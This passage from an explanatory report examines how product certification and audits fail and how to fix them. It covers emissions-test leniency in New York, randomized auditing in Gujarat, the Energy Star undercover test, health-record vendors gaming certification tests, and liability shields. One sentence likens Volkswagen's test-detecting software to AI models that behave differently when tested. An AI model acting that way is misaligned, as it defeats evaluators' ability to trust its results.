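The certifier's future earnings therefore have to be worth at least six times what it earns from an average seller. If two certifiers split the business equally, each earns $6.25 per seller, but the largest bribe is still $75, so each one's future earnings have to be worth at least twelve times what it earns per seller.

Strausz concludes that reputation works best when one certifier does all the certifying, and that an honest certifier may have to charge more than the normal profit-maximizing fee. UL nearly had such a monopoly before OSHA opened the field to other laboratories. The model also explains that makers hire a certifier instead of vouching for themselves because a certifier can take only one maker's bribe at a time, and doing so puts its future business from many makers at risk.

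Reputation may also protect only part of a market. *The Market for Liars* describes a model in which reputable auditors refuse bribes and charge higher fees, while disreputable ones accept bribes because even persistent refusal would not earn them a good reputation. A client that wants a false report can therefore identify auditors who will accept a bribe.

Strausz's result depends on buyers discovering a product's true quality after they use it. They will soon notice if a battery runs down too quickly. But if a heater starts a fire in one home in 100,000, most buyers will never learn of the fault, and investigators may not trace the fire to the heater. So concern for its reputation gives a reviewer the least reason to be honest about rare, serious faults, which are the ones safety reviews most need to find.

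### Emissions tests in New York

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, measured how reviewers behave when they compete for clients. New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private businesses, mostly repair shops, to run them. The state fixed the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete by charging less, but they could compete by passing cars. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year, and a station that lost an owner could also lose years of repair work.

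Bennett and colleagues analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and adjusted for the neighborhood and for each car's model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so each additional rival led a station to pass roughly one more of every 100 cars that should have failed.

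Stations were not randomly placed, so something else about crowded areas could have raised pass rates. Several comparisons make that less likely:

- Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbors.
- Rivals made a difference for cars from 1996 to 2000, but had little effect on newer ones, whose tests were harder to falsify.
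- Rivals had no clear effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.
- New stations, which had to win customers, responded to rivals more strongly than established ones.

Competition explains only a small part of the leniency. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, which Bennett and colleagues cite, estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed an older type of test. A station with no rival nearby can still lose a customer to another a few miles away. The risk of punishment was also low. In 2010 the state conducted nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits but revoked only 66 licenses and suspended 109.

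In most industries, competition appears to improve conduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports that firms do worse in the market after they misbehave, but the effect is significant only if they face competition. Customers cheated by one company can buy from another. At an emissions testing station, however, the customer gains from the cheating, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in the choice of station.

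Even the only voluntary reviewer in a field has some competition, because its clients, unlike New York's drivers, can skip review altogether.

### The Gujarat experiment

Limiting the number of reviewers may not be enough to keep them honest. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note that recent American history suggests even audit markets with very few firms need government oversight. They tested a different remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat by changing how auditors got work and how they were paid.

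Since 1996 a court order had required Gujarat's more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year and reported pollution readings to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules already required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports.

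These safeguards did not work. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, although an honest one at a typical textile factory cost about $800. Many auditors evidently saved money by skipping some measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

The experiment included all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system that ran for two years. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

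The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each reformed plant and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 50 percent more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

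Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of ordinary plants, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
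|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the reformed system than at plants under the ordinary one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

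The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few plants outside the reform had extremely high readings, which accounted for part of the estimated reduction. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

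Honest audits changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because an accurate report put them at the greatest risk of penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened to close plants or ordered their power cut in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

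The experiment cannot show which part of the reform worked. Every reformed plant got randomly assigned auditors, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together, because the sample was too small to test them separately. There is some weaker evidence about the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the bonus began, but all of their auditors became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

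Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing them. Back-checks alone would leave plants free to hire the most lenient auditor. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements. In the earlier calculation, assignment and central payment reduced the fees an auditor could lose by being honest, while back-checks raised the chance that a dishonest auditor would be caught.

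The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and the researchers tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300. But they followed the reform for only two years, and back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

A voluntary program would also have the problem that firms can leave if they dislike the reviewer they get. The Gujarat reform did not noticeably drive plants away, since about 70 percent of the plants in each group submitted audits. But the state could close a plant that failed to submit one.

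### Which auditors find more

Global brands hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them, but these audits can miss serious dangers. In 2012, auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits that one large company carried out at almost 6,000 suppliers. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8 percent fewer when the supplier or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. They also reported 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the same factory before, even after the researchers adjusted for problems the factory had fixed since earlier visits.

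Teams whose best-trained member had taken seven more training courses reported about one more violation per audit. Auditors with more experience also reported more violations, though each extra year added less. Teams with at least one woman reported about 5 to 7 percent more violations than all-male teams. Unannounced visits made no clear difference.

The effect of who paid looks small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. One reason may be that these auditors all worked for one large company with a reputation to protect, and the brands usually decided who would pay. Short and colleagues also had no back-checks, so they could count only the violations auditors reported, and a longer list may come from a more careful auditor or from one who cites trivial problems.

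### Capture without bribery

The 4 percent drop when auditors returned to a factory suggests that familiarity alone can soften a review. Short and colleagues offer two explanations. Returning auditors tend to look for the problems they found last time and overlook new ones. They may also come to see things as the factory's managers do. Earlier research similarly found that government inspectors tended to give the benefit of the doubt to firms they had ongoing relationships with.

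Relying on firms for information can have a similar effect. The AMA's drug council relied on drug makers' research, much as the FDA's crop reviewers rely on developers' summaries. A reviewer in this position may not know which questions the firm has left out. It may also avoid difficult questions for fear that the firm will share less next time.

That fear is realistic in a voluntary program, where a firm can withhold its next product. If continued access is worth 30 to the reviewer, the earlier calculation applies even to a reviewer that charges nothing. An agency that measures its success by the number of firms it reviews has an extra reason to please them.

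Some reviewers work for agencies that benefit when the industry grows, which gives them a reason to be lenient even if nobody bribes them. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, so a strict safety decision could set back its other goal. Congress split the commission in 1974 and gave safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Minerals Management Service collected the government's income from offshore oil and also oversaw drilling safety, until the government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

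A reviewer who wants a job in the industry might go easy on a possible employer, or might be especially thorough to show off useful skills. A former editor of JAMA became president of the drug makers' trade association, and some of INPO's inspectors are on loan from utilities and will return to them, but neither fact shows that the editor or the inspectors were lenient.

A reviewer's current employer can matter as much as a future one. Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that emissions inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rates of their new stations. Inspectors earned hourly wages and seldom took bribes, so they were probably doing what their employers wanted. Ethics training for inspectors would not change the station's incentive to pass cars.

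### Expertise and safeguards

Defenders of close ties between reviewers and industry reply that reviewers need expertise, and that the people who best understand a reactor, for example, have usually worked at one. The NSA's evaluators were independent of computer makers, but many lacked experience. Short and colleagues' finding that trained and experienced auditors report more violations also supports this argument. In a study of thousands of audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved more when auditors were highly trained or the brand's monitoring program signaled cooperation, and especially when both were true.

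This is a good argument for hiring people from the industry and letting reviewers talk openly with a firm's engineers, but not for letting the firm choose or pay the reviewer. The Gujarat auditors had the same skills under both systems, but they worked more honestly when the plant was not their customer.

Under most safeguards that governments have tried, the firm is still the reviewer's customer. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit American public companies, and investigates and fines their auditors. The act also restricted what other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited. In 2008 the major credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to collect payment up front, but an issuer could still take its next bond to another agency. Duflo and colleagues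 wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

Strausz warned that separating auditing from consulting could backfire. An auditor that can't sell consulting has less future income to lose if a scandal ruins its reputation, though it also has less reason to fear offending a client. The overall effect of the separation therefore depends on how likely a false report is to come to light.

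Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Rotation limits how familiar auditors become with a company, but each new auditor has to learn the company's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where this learning is expensive. A review program could also keep the same organization on a case but change some of its staff, which would preserve the organization's records while bringing in someone who had not seen the product before. But rotation is unlikely to be enough on its own. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years in a row at any plant, and auditors still falsified readings because the plant chose the next auditor.

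## How do products pass a review without being what it certifies?

An honest reviewer can still approve a product that doesn't match its certificate. The back-checks in Gujarat exposed auditors who reported false readings, but accurate reporting is not enough if the reviewer sees only paperwork or the maker knows exactly what will be tested. The tested sample may also be better than the goods in the shops, and a maker can change a product after it passes.

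### The gasoline-powered alarm clock

In 2009 investigators from the GAO invented four manufacturers and applied to join Energy Star. Each company consisted of little more than a website, a rented mailbox and a cell phone. All four became partners within two weeks, and nobody from the program called or visited them, according to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010). The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist. Program staff approved 15, rejected two, and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

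One of the approved products was an 18-inch-high alarm clock that ran on gasoline. The application described it as "easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet". The automated application system flagged only unusual data, and the investigators had entered plausible energy figures. EPA officials told GAO that probably no one had read the description.

Another was a room air cleaner, and the photograph on its maker's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The form had a space for a UL file number as evidence that the cleaner met a safety standard for ozone, but the investigators left it blank. When program staff asked about the missing number, the investigators replied by email that the cleaner met the standard. The staff accepted this without contacting UL.

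Staff approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and a refrigerator within a day. They questioned a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20 percent more efficient than any on their list, but an email repeating the figure satisfied them.

Only four of the 20 products needed outside verification. The investigators claimed that the Home Ventilating Institute, an industry body, had tested their ventilating fan. Staff checked, found that it had not, and rejected the fan. They also rejected a light bulb that lacked results from an accredited laboratory. The other two were the air cleaner and a string of decorative lights, which got no decision. Staff rejected the fake product both times they insisted on outside verification.

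The label was valuable even to a company with nothing to sell. Real businesses found one of the fake manufacturers on the Energy Star website and asked to place large, recurring orders for its power adapter. Federal agencies generally had to buy labeled or similarly efficient products, and the government was about to spend nearly $300 million on rebates for people who bought labeled appliances.

Officials replied that the program also relied on tests after sale and on manufacturers reporting one another. Competitors' complaints had already led the Department of Energy to challenge how LG tested some of its refrigerators. GAO did not evaluate these safeguards, but tests after sale were rare. The EPA ran none in the program's first ten years and tested only 244 models from 2002 to 2009, according to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011). By 2009 the program listed more than 40,000 models.

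The undercover test showed that fake products could get the label, but not how many real products had it without meeting the standard. A Department of Energy pilot program gives a better idea of that number. In 2010 the department bought one unit each of 239 labeled models, covering seven types of household appliance, and sent them to independent laboratories. If a unit missed the Energy Star standard by more than 5 percent, the department could test more units of that model.

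The Department of Energy (2012) reported that 44 models, or 18 percent, missed the standard by that much on the first test. Twelve met it after the laboratories tested more units, so a single bad result can be misleading. The department referred 24 models, 10 percent of the total, to the EPA for action. It did no further tests on the other eight, in some cases because they were no longer on sale. Results varied widely by product. The department referred 13 of the 77 room air conditioners but none of the 19 water heaters.

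### Testing what shops sell

In September 2009, before the GAO published its results, the two agencies agreed to tighten the program. Since January 2011, a new product has needed approval from a certifier that the EPA recognizes, based on tests in a recognized laboratory. Accreditation bodies check that the certifiers and laboratories are competent. A manufacturer may still use its own laboratory if that laboratory is accredited or a certifier supervises the tests.

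Each year, certifiers also have to retest some of the models they have approved. The EPA can nominate up to half of these models, and the certifier picks the rest at random, according to ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities*. The EPA can use its nominations to have products it suspects retested, and because the other models are chosen at random, no manufacturer can be sure its products won't be tested.

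Where possible, the certifier takes the product from a shop or warehouse. It may not let the manufacturer choose the sample, since a manufacturer could pick its best unit or build one specially. If a product is too expensive to buy or is made to order, the certifier may supervise a test at the factory instead.

If a product fails, the certifier must tell the EPA within two business days. Under the procedure GAO described in 2011, the manufacturer then had 20 days to respond before the EPA decided whether to disqualify the model. The EPA has no special enforcement powers over the program, but it can make a company stop using the Energy Star label because it owns the trademark.

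The new system left some conflicts of interest in place. Manufacturers pay for the tests, and a certifier that retests a model may have to report that its own approval was wrong. The Department of Energy's separate testing program is closer to an independent recheck, because the department pays for it and selects the products.

The EPA disqualified 53 models in 2011 as the new tests began, according to its *2011 Achievements in Brief*. The compliance rate was 93 percent in 2012, according to Contracting Business' *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (2013). EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports a rate of 94 percent for 2023, when certifiers tested 1,218 models and the EPA disqualified 74.

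Results seem to have improved for the seven types of appliance in the 2010 pilot. In 2023 certifiers tested 189 models of those types, and the EPA disqualified at most six, or about 3 percent. In the pilot, the Department of Energy had referred 10 percent to the EPA. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a referral does not always end in disqualification and some models disqualified in 2023 had failed their tests in an earlier year.

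Light bulbs and fixtures did much worse, making up 45 of the 74 models disqualified in 2023 but only about a ninth of those tested. Before 2011, the Energy Star program still took refrigerator makers at their word but already required independent laboratory results for compact fluorescent bulbs. This stricter check before approval did not ensure that the bulbs in shops were good. Of the 424 models tested between January 2010 and April 2014, 174 failed at least one test, some only marginally, according to figures in *Overview of CFL Verification Testing Results Jan 2010-Apr 2014* (Jantz-Sell, 2014).

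Some faults in LED bulbs take a long time to appear. The EPA has laboratories check the bulbs' performance at the start, after 3,000 hours and after 6,000 hours. Reaching 6,000 hours takes at least 250 days, even if the bulb stays on the whole time. Several brands may sell the same bulb from one factory, so when a bulb fails, the EPA notifies every brand that sells it.

In 2013 the EPA began requiring extra tests from brands whose bulb suppliers had a poor record. The brands also had to document that the supplier had improved its quality control. ENERGY STAR reports that disqualifications of compact fluorescent bulbs then "decreased meaningfully", though it offers no comparison with bulbs that were not subject to these requirements.

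A label can also mislead buyers when the test is accurate but the standard is old. The EPA aims to set ENERGY STAR standards that roughly the most efficient quarter of models can meet. It estimated that more than 87 percent of standard-sized dishwashers would meet a standard written in 2008, so it replaced that standard with one that about 21 percent would meet. But the EPA has not worked on updating standards since early 2025, when news emerged that it planned to end the program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026). The EPA and the Department of Energy now plan to move the program to the Department of Energy by July 2027. The longer the standards stay the same, the less the label will distinguish efficient products from ordinary ones.

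### How many manufacturers left?

In 2011 GAO interviewed 23 randomly chosen manufacturers in the program, too few to represent all of them. Twenty-one said outside certification had raised the cost of getting the label, and 13 said it took longer. Two had considered leaving the program because of the changes. Eight had considered certifying fewer products, and four had considered certifying more. Small manufacturers worried most about the expense, as did a maker of specialty products that could not spread the cost of a test over many sales.

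The EPA made every manufacturer sign a new agreement by November 2010 but did not track how many declined, so it is unclear how many left. The program had more than 2,400 manufacturers in 2009 and about 1,500 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of labeled models rose from more than 40,000 to more than 45,000.

These figures are consistent with many small companies leaving, but they could also have other explanations. Mergers reduce the number of companies without removing products, and at the end of 2024 the EPA dropped most lighting from the program because ordinary lighting had become so efficient. Either way, the stricter checks did not empty the program.

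Buyers gave manufacturers a strong reason to stay in the program. Some manufacturers told GAO that they needed the label to get their products into important stores, and one sold almost entirely to governments that had to buy labeled products. Manufacturers complained that the label had become hard to do without, yet they had no independent body to appeal to if the EPA took it away. GAO recommended that the EPA consider whether to create such an appeal.

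### Sixteen drug codes

The government paid even more directly for participation in another voluntary program, the certification of electronic health records. Under a 2009 law, doctors and hospitals could receive federal payments for using certified software. A software company could legally sell an uncertified system, but its customers would not get the money. By 2021, 96 percent of nonfederal general hospitals and 78 percent of office-based doctors had certified software.

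To get a product certified, a company had to declare that the product met the government's criteria and then pass tests run by an accredited private certifier. This program therefore had the independent testing that Energy Star had lacked.

One criterion required the software to be able to retrieve any standardized drug code from a complete database. These codes let a pharmacy's computer recognize exactly what a doctor has prescribed. The certification test used only 16 codes, and the program from eClinicalWorks, one of the country's largest vendors of health-record software, passed. The government alleged that the company had typed those 16 codes directly into its program instead of building the required function, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*.

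Choosing the codes at random and keeping them secret would have made this trick useless. A program that knew only 16 codes out of many thousands would have had almost no chance of passing. But a secret test of 16 codes would still miss smaller gaps:

chance of passing = (share of codes the software handles)¹⁶

Software that handles 90 percent of the codes would pass about 19 percent of the time, and software that handles 99 percent would pass about 85 percent of the time. To catch rare faults, a certifier needs a longer test as well as a secret one.

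The government also alleged that the software kept inaccurate records of what users did, did not meet the requirements for moving patients' data to a competitor's system, and in some situations failed to record orders for scans or to check reliably for dangerous drug interactions. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017) suggested that the allegations arguably read like "hyper-technical critiques". That may be fair for some of the faults, since any large program has bugs, but it is harder to say of the drug codes, because typing in the codes a test looks for defeats the test's purpose.

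In RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, health technology expert Stanley Nachimson compared the case to Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Testing a few unexpected drug codes would have exposed eClinicalWorks, but a new laboratory test might not have exposed Volkswagen if the car could still tell it was in a laboratory. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road. AI models that behave differently when tested pose the same problem.

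In 2017 eClinicalWorks and several of its employees agreed to pay $155 million in a settlement. The company and its three founders were responsible for nearly all of it. A developer paid $50,000, and two project managers paid $15,000 each. The settlement also covered allegations that the company had paid customers to promote its software. No court decided whether any of the allegations were true.

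The certifier had not uncovered the problem. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, brought the case under a law that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money, and he received about $30 million. The lawsuit was possible because federal payments depended on the certificate, so a voluntary program without subsidies could not count on such lawsuits.

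As part of the settlement, eClinicalWorks accepted five years of supervision. An outside organization had to assess its quality controls and report to the health department's inspector general twice a year. The company also had to warn customers promptly about safety problems and give them updated software for free. Customers could have their data transferred to another vendor without a penalty, which made it easier to leave if the software was poor.

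The rules for all vendors were already changing. In October 2016 the health department gave itself the power to review certified software directly instead of relying on the certifiers. Two months later Congress made testing in real-world settings a condition of certification. A 2020 rule put this into effect by requiring companies to publish yearly plans and results for testing their software in the kinds of clinics and hospitals where they sold it. This made it harder to pass by preparing for a short demonstration, but the companies designed and ran the tests themselves.

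eClinicalWorks was not the only vendor accused of gaming certification. The Justice Department also alleged that Greenway Health had altered the software it used in its test, and that NextGen Healthcare had passed with the help of an extra program designed only for the test. Greenway settled for about $57 million in 2019 and NextGen for $31 million in 2023, again without a finding of liability. All three companies kept selling health-record software.

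### What the remedies cost

A reviewer can publish the full list of functions it expects and keep only the specific test questions secret. This secrecy does little harm to a company that has built the required functions. The company would have more reason to object to a vague standard, as computer makers did when the NSA's evaluators interpreted the Orange Book in ways the makers had not expected.

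Buying samples from shops catches both deliberate substitution and honest manufacturing faults. In a case that came to light in 2010, the appliance maker Haier found that a defective part might have caused four of its freezer models to use more energy than it had reported. Testing a good early sample would not have revealed the defect. But each round of tests costs money, and under Energy Star the manufacturer pays.

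Re-examining products after every change is hardest on companies that update often, such as the computer makers in the NSA's program, but a reviewer can reduce the work by checking only the parts that affect what it certifies. For some commercial kitchen equipment, Energy Star certifiers may inspect the components that affect energy use instead of repeating the full test. They verified 58 models of steam cookers, ovens and dishwashers this way in 2023, according to EPA. This is cheaper, but it would miss a fault in how the parts work together.

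These checks accomplish little if a product that fails can keep its certificate. But withdrawing certification can hurt customers who did nothing wrong. A doctor whose software lost its certification could lose federal payments or have to replace the system. A reviewer may hesitate to withdraw certification, especially from a product that thousands of people use.

The table lists these remedies along with laboratory testing, the main fix to Energy Star. Manufacturers reported the cost of laboratory testing, but the other costs are inferred from how each remedy works.

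| Failure | Symptom | Remedy | Cost in participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer reads paperwork but tests nothing | Very fast approvals, sometimes of absurd products | Laboratory tests before approval | Small firms may leave or submit fewer products because of fees and delays |
| The maker knows the exact test items | The product passes the test but fails in ordinary use | Undisclosed test items based on a published standard | Low for firms that meet the standard; firms that relied on preparing for the test may leave |
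| The tested sample is better than the goods on sale | Units from shops do worse than the original sample | Testing of the product as sold | Repeated fees, and a continuing risk of public failure |
| The maker changes the product after approval | Faults begin with a new part or version | Re-examination after changes that could affect the result | Highest for firms that update often, unless the reviewer checks only what changed |
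| A product fails but keeps its approval | Known failures remain on the approved list | Power to withdraw approval | Firms that depend on the approval may fear a mistaken decision, unless they can appeal |

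## Should passing a review reduce a firm's liability?

Legislators can offset the burden of a stricter review by offering a liability shield to firms that pass. The shield costs the government nothing, but people injured by the product recover less from the firm, or nothing.

Liability affects voluntary reviews in two other ways. An injured person may sue the reviewer for approving the product carelessly, and an insurer that covers the firm against lawsuits may charge it less if the product passes.

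### How a shield changes a firm's choices

Suppose a product has a 20 percent chance of causing harm that costs 100, and precautions that cost the firm 5 would cut that chance to 10 percent. A firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes expects to pay 20 for harm without the precautions and 10 with them. It takes the precautions because they save it 10 and cost only 5.

Now suppose a law spares firms 60 percent of the damages if their product passed a review. The firm expects to pay 8 in damages without the precautions and 4 with them. The precautions now save the firm only 4, so it will skip them unless the reviewer requires them and checks that the firm took them.

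| | Precautions taken | Expected harm | Firm's total cost | Victims' unpaid losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Yes | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Shield, and the reviewer verifies precautions | Yes | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Shield, and the reviewer verifies nothing | No | 20 | 8 | 12 |

Even with a strict reviewer, the shield saves the firm 6, more than the precautions cost, so it could persuade many firms to join a demanding review. But the firm saves slightly more with a lax reviewer, and the expected harm is then twice as high.

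If the shield covered less than half of the damages, this firm would still have enough reason to take the precautions on its own. Legislators would have to guess the limit for real products. A larger shield also gives the firm less reason to take precautions that the reviewer does not check.

Liability often works imperfectly even without a shield, though the example assumes otherwise. Suppose a court can collect at most 40 from the firm because that is all it has. The firm expects to pay 8 in damages without the precautions and 4 with them, so it won't spend 5 on precautions. If a review required the precautions and halved the firm's maximum liability to 20, the firm would join, because it would expect to pay 7 in total (5 for precautions and 2 in damages) instead of 8. Expected harm would fall from 20 to 10, and victims' unpaid losses from 12 to 8.

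A liability shield is easiest to justify for dangers that lawsuits already deter poorly, such as a disaster that would bankrupt the firm or an injury that is hard to trace to its product. But a reviewer's concern for its reputation is also a weak safeguard against rare or untraceable harm.

Insurance can reward passing a review without any change in the law. An insurer that covered a firm's full liability would charge a careless firm a premium of about 20 and a careful one about 10, if it could tell them apart. A trustworthy review lets it do so, much as UL's tests did for fire insurers. If the liability shield removes 60 percent of the damages, the difference in premiums shrinks from 10 to 4, and insurers have less reason to insist on a strict reviewer.

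### The SAFETY Act

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002, or SAFETY Act. It offers liability protections to companies whose anti-terrorism products and services pass a review by the Department of Homeland Security. A notice in the Federal Register (2003) described the protections as "critical incentives" for developing and using such technology. Companies can still sell these products and services without a review, but they don't get the protections.

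Designation, one of the Act's two main levels of protection, limits what a seller can owe to third parties after a terrorist attack to an amount of insurance the department approves. It also sends lawsuits to federal court and rules out punitive damages, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Tech Trends*. The insurance requirement is important because it leaves some money for victims.

Certification under the SAFETY Act adds a presumption that the "government contractor defense" applies, according to the Department of Homeland Security. That defense normally protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications, and it can defeat a claim completely. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when it gave the department information. A seller that deceives the department therefore risks losing this protection.

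Greater protection requires a longer record of use. The Department of Homeland Security advises sellers to apply for Designation if a technology has some history of use and for Certification if it has a substantial one. A developmental form of Designation covers technologies that have not yet been tested in the field. Some of these reviews therefore happen before general sale and others well after it.

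In its application, a seller describes its technology and explains how it meets the Act's criteria. Staff usually check within 30 days that the application is complete, and most complete applications get a decision within 120 days, according to the department's guidance. That is much faster than the NSA's computer evaluations. Protection typically expires after five years unless the seller renews it.

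SecurityInfoWatch reports that the department counts more than 1,000 approved technologies. The liability protection evidently attracts applicants, but that total is little help in estimating what share of the market participates, and it doesn't show whether the reviews improved the products.

The Act was first tested in court after the October 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, in which a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel killed dozens of people at a music festival across the street. The following year the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, sued survivors and victims' families, asking federal courts to declare that it owed them nothing. MGM relied on the SAFETY Act approval of Contemporary Services Corporation, which had provided security at the festival and, according to The Nevada Independent, boasted on its website of holding the highest level. MGM did not claim to have approval of its own.

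Brian Finch, a lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting victims*, thought MGM's suit was "in error". The Act applies only if the secretary of homeland security determines that an event was an act of terrorism, and no secretary had done so for a mass shooting by July 2018, according to the law firm Venable (2018). The Richard Harris Law Firm asked how guards at a concert could shield a hotel from its own negligence in letting the gunman bring in his weapons. MGM later agreed to pay victims up to $800 million in a settlement that left the dispute over the Act unresolved.

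The SAFETY Act is therefore better evidence that firms will apply for liability protection than evidence of how that protection affects safety. It probably has little effect on how careful firms are day to day, because it covers only terrorist attacks. For example, it doesn't protect the maker of a baggage scanner that catches fire when there has been no attack.

### Ohio's cybersecurity defense

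Ohio gives legal protection to firms that follow a recognized cybersecurity standard and does not require an outside review. Since November 2018, a business sued over a data breach has had a defense if it maintained and followed a written cybersecurity program that "reasonably conforms" to an industry framework, according to the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe Harbor Requirements* (2023). Burgess (2018) explains in *Ohio's Data Protection Act* that the law is an incentive and does not punish businesses that ignore it.

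The defense applies to tort claims, such as negligence, but not to claims that the business broke a contract or a statute, according to *Ohio Enacts Unique Safe Harbor to Reduce Data Breach Litigation Risks*. Customers who had a contract with the business may therefore still be able to sue.

The business has to prove in court that it followed the standard. It cannot choose a lenient certifier beforehand, but it also cannot be sure that its program is good enough until a judge or jury decides, which makes the defense less valuable than a certificate. Businesses don't register their programs with the state, so it is hard to tell how many adopted one because of the law. A rise in cybersecurity spending after 2018 would not show that the law had an effect, since firms elsewhere were also spending more.

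### Suing a careless reviewer

In the 1960s, American courts considered whether an injured person could sue a reviewer. In January 1963, a fire extinguisher exploded during a fire at an apartment building in Arlington, Virginia, injuring Allen Hempstead, a worker. UL had listed the extinguisher, which carried a label with UL's name and the word "Inspected". Hempstead sued both the manufacturer and UL.

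In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), UL argued that it owed Hempstead nothing because it had neither made nor sold the extinguisher and had no contract with him. A federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss the claim. The judge found no earlier decision on the liability of a testing company, so he relied on a general principle of negligence law that someone who takes on a task that protects other people, and increases their risk by doing it carelessly, can be liable to them.

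The judge also noted that Arlington's fire code let officials rely on a laboratory's listing when they chose extinguishers for apartment buildings. UL's influence over buyers helped show why its carelessness could injure strangers. UL said it only checked products against its standards and did not approve designs, but the judge called that "straining at words".

Two years later, in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion about Hearst, the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*. Zayda Hanberry said she had bought a pair of shoes because they carried the magazine's seal, and then slipped on her kitchen floor the same day. She alleged that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. The court held that Hearst had "loaned its reputation" to the shoes and so had a duty to take ordinary care before issuing its seal.

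The court limited Hearst's liability in a way that suits a reviewer that tests samples. Hearst could be liable if a reasonable examination would have revealed that the shoes' design or material was dangerous, but not just because one pair had a manufacturing defect, since it had never promised to examine every pair. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the same court declined to extend the decision to a magazine that had only run a product's advertisement.

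The rulings allowed Hempstead and Hanberry to continue their claims. Neither had yet proved carelessness, and the courts did not order UL or Hearst to pay anything.

### The PIP breast implants

A much larger dispute arose in Europe over implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which had secretly filled many of them with industrial silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system.

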